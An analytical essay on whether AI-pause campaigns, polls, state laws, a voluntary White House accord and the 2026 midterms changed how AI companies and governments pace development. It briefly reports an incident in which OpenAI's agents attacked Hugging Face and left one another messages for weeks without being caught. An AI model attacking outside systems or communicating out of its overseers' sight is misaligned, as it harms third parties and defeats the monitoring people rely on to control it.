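Companies slowed down several times in 2026, but no campaign has clearly caused a developer or a government to do so. The companies cited accidents and weak security as their reasons. If campaigning works, it probably works less directly, by making restraint seem reasonable to people in power, or by giving them a ready proposal when an accident frightens them. Such effects are hard to trace because the same alarming model often prompts both the campaign and the response.

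### Three appeals

The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most respected researchers, as well as Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

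No lab paused in response to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and Musk, who had signed it, founded a new AI company the same year. That autumn, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The letter probably helped make AI risk front-page news, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were doing that anyway. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

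In October 2025 the institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. No government adopted the ban, and seven weeks after the statement Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

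The closest thing to a result is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill resembles the 2025 statement, but the attack on Hugging Face came between them. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorization, and today's best models can arguably do both.

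*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July 2026 and asked the US government to support tools for slowing down. Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes an early estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

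Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "softpedaling". He compared AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2–20% chance of collapsing and others more than 90%, and said officials would close such a bridge immediately. thezvi would also have preferred a statement that mentioned stopping, but thinks many people would then not have signed it. Still, the vagueness is a drawback. As the policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out, the statement neither describes any intervention nor offers evidence that would convince a legislator.

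Two months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about superintelligence. This is the closest any government has come to doing what the signatories asked, but there is no evidence that their statement led to the agreement.

### Why the companies changed position

Accidents explain more of the restraint so far than anything else does. OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only eight days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and both companies that paused training in the summer said incidents were the reason. The attack also changed the mind of thezvi, who had thought it would be premature to force labs to slow down. Afterwards he wrote that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its alignment problems.

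But Anthropic had already argued for tools to pace AI development in June, before the attack. OpenAI could also have responded to the accident by only building a better test environment. The campaign may have helped shape the response by giving rival companies a position they could hold together in public. thezvi considers "pace" a much better choice of word than "pause", and six weeks later Amodei used "pace" in the title of his essay. Amodei had signed the statement, so this shows that he and the campaigners agreed, but not who persuaded whom.

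The companies also had commercial reasons. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted new models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Companies facing unpredictable restrictions have good reason to ask for predictable ones that also bind their rivals. The government orders held back finished models, which no open letter has done, but they didn't stop anyone from training the next ones.

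The November elections came too late to explain the changes made over the summer and in September. They are a more plausible influence on the limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in the last nine days of November, when the company could expect a Congress much keener on regulation.

The clearest case of pressure changing a decision concerns a political donation rather than the pace of AI development. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he dropped the second gift amid massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. They had objected after the network helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress.

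### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to go more slowly, and have for years. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, gives the split by party as 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Three earlier polls, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, used different questions:

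| Date | Sample | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Slow down AI development or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| 2025 | American public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite mistakes? | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |
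| 24–28 September 2026 | American adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The questions differ, so the fall from 72% to 64% doesn't show that people have become more relaxed. The 2026 question offers a comfortable middle answer, while the 2025 one encourages people to choose caution by pairing speed with mistakes. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned both 2023 polls, itself favours caution. Still, the results of all four polls lean towards caution. If most people already favoured caution in 2023, public opinion alone can't explain why companies changed their approach in 2026.

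None of these questions measures what people would give up for a slower pace, though the 2026 poll comes closest. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents could rate every goal as important, so their answers don't show how they would choose if the goals conflicted.

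### How much voters care

A majority opinion can still have little effect if people vote on other issues. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 23% of voters called data centres, or possibly AI and data centres together, crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called the issue a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the question was about data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that it was about both. Under either wording, voters could have chosen these answers because of their electricity bills, without thinking about loss of control of AI.

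Other issues mattered more than data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin put the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ahead of them, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one.

The Free Press Journal counts 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres in ten states, and voters passed all but one. This could slow AI a little, whatever the voters' motives. Texas, whose new governor wants a moratorium on construction, accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. If none of that capacity were built, in Texas or elsewhere, the country would have at most a quarter less. The computing power used for the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, so the delay would be about two months. In practice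 it would be shorter, because much of the construction would move to other states.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. They also have to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

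New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has laws about particular uses of AI. One, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and another bans the use of AI as a therapist.

These laws require developers to disclose information, but none of them stops or delays a training run. Two earlier bills would have gone further. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it.

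Disclosure could still help a later regulator decide when to act. But SB 53 may also discourage companies from promising restraint, because a company that writes a pause into its plan can be fined for ignoring it. Nearly eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

### A voluntary accord and a president opposed to limits

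Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. On 29 September 2026, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) instead signed a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

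An outside auditor might catch the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents leave one another messages for weeks. But the accord doesn't cap anything or require a company to wait for the auditor's approval. It also gave the president an answer to people who wanted a law, five weeks before an election. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

### After the midterms

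Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if all their own senators agreed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

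Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this obstacle because it favours light rules that the president could accept. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and demands for documents before any broad law, which it says may not pass before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident.

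The FRONTIER Act is probably the most important bill to watch. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because it covers models used only inside a company, it could apply to a case like the July attack. But the power is limited to emergencies, and the Secretary would work for a president who opposes slowing down AI development.

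The bill's history shows how much the politics have changed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law and would require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, so the stronger bill may get fewer Republican votes.

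Campaign spending in support of stricter regulation has had mixed results. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has Anthropic's backing, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. The success rates can't be compared because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost.

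*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) adds that both groups largely stayed out of most general elections. The national swing to the Democrats therefore explains the new majorities much better than either group's spending does. The industry's opponents did change how it campaigned. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI funding groups were changing tactics by October after a backlash in both parties.

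Political spending is also more effective at blocking a law than at passing one. As NDTV Profit points out, opponents need to win over only one chamber or the president, while supporters need all three. Candidates also don't always do what their donors want. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, supported state AI rules after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

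Limits on selling chips to China are among the measures most likely to pass, and House leaders of both parties support them. A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia contributed more to the latest push for these limits than any safety campaign did.

### Where the effort should go

Advocates disagree about what to do with limited money and people. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban first. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 post which says they believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". If they are right, the years that researchers spend on alignment now are largely wasted, and those people should help to get the ban. (Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.)

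Carlsmith wants people to work on restraint and technical safety at the same time. He thinks alignment research makes a difference in many realistic futures, some with a slowdown and some without. Relying entirely on a ban makes sense only for someone who is very confident that humanity can't survive any other way. He works for a company whose strategy depends on alignment research succeeding, but the argument doesn't require trusting that company. The research would still be available if a ban failed, and someone would need to do more of it during a short pause.

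Carlsmith argues that campaigning for restraint should be judged by the effect of additional effort, not by the overall chance of success. This is a reply to the many people worried about AI who think campaigning is wasted effort because rival governments will never agree to hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred more campaigners would raise the chance of a binding agreement from 2% to 2.3%, and that the agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Their work would then cut the risk by 0.003 × 20 = 0.06 points on average. If the same people would cut it by 0.05 points as alignment researchers, they should campaign, even though the campaign will almost certainly fail.

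If a hundred more people would raise the chance of a ban only to 2.2%, campaigning is worth 0.04 points and they should do research instead. Even if a ban were already 40% likely, they would have no more reason to campaign if they could hardly change the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares think the research is worth close to nothing, so on their view almost any increase in the chance of a ban is enough to justify campaigning. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much alignment research can achieve, and only partly about politics.

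Nobody can measure an increase of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of a treaty. The record since 2023 suggests that this chance changes a lot over time, since the same request can fail one year and win support from the industry's leaders three years later. Advocacy probably has the most effect just after an incident, if campaigners already have a proposal and allies. Campaigning in quiet years would then be useful mainly as preparation, and would seem to be failing until an incident occurred.

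Some technical work also directly supports restraint. thezvi mentions research by MIRI showing that anyone with enough information about a model's run can reproduce its internal calculations exactly. Inspectors could use this to check whether a data centre did what its owner declared. Governments won't get such tools if everyone who could build them is campaigning instead.

Other people try to influence companies from the inside. thezvi urges lab employees to organise now because they will probably lose their leverage over time. That is plausible if AI systems take over more of their work. A reader commented that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023. The same reader doubted that *Pacing the Frontier* would move the government, and noted that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons never became an important voice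 in politics. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they make it easier for officials to justify acting.

The evidence supports the first reader's view of where employees have the most influence. Employees reversed the dismissal of a chief executive and stopped a donation, both times by opposing a decision that directly concerned them. They have not yet publicly forced a lab to delay a model, and *Pacing the Frontier* did not test whether they could, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.
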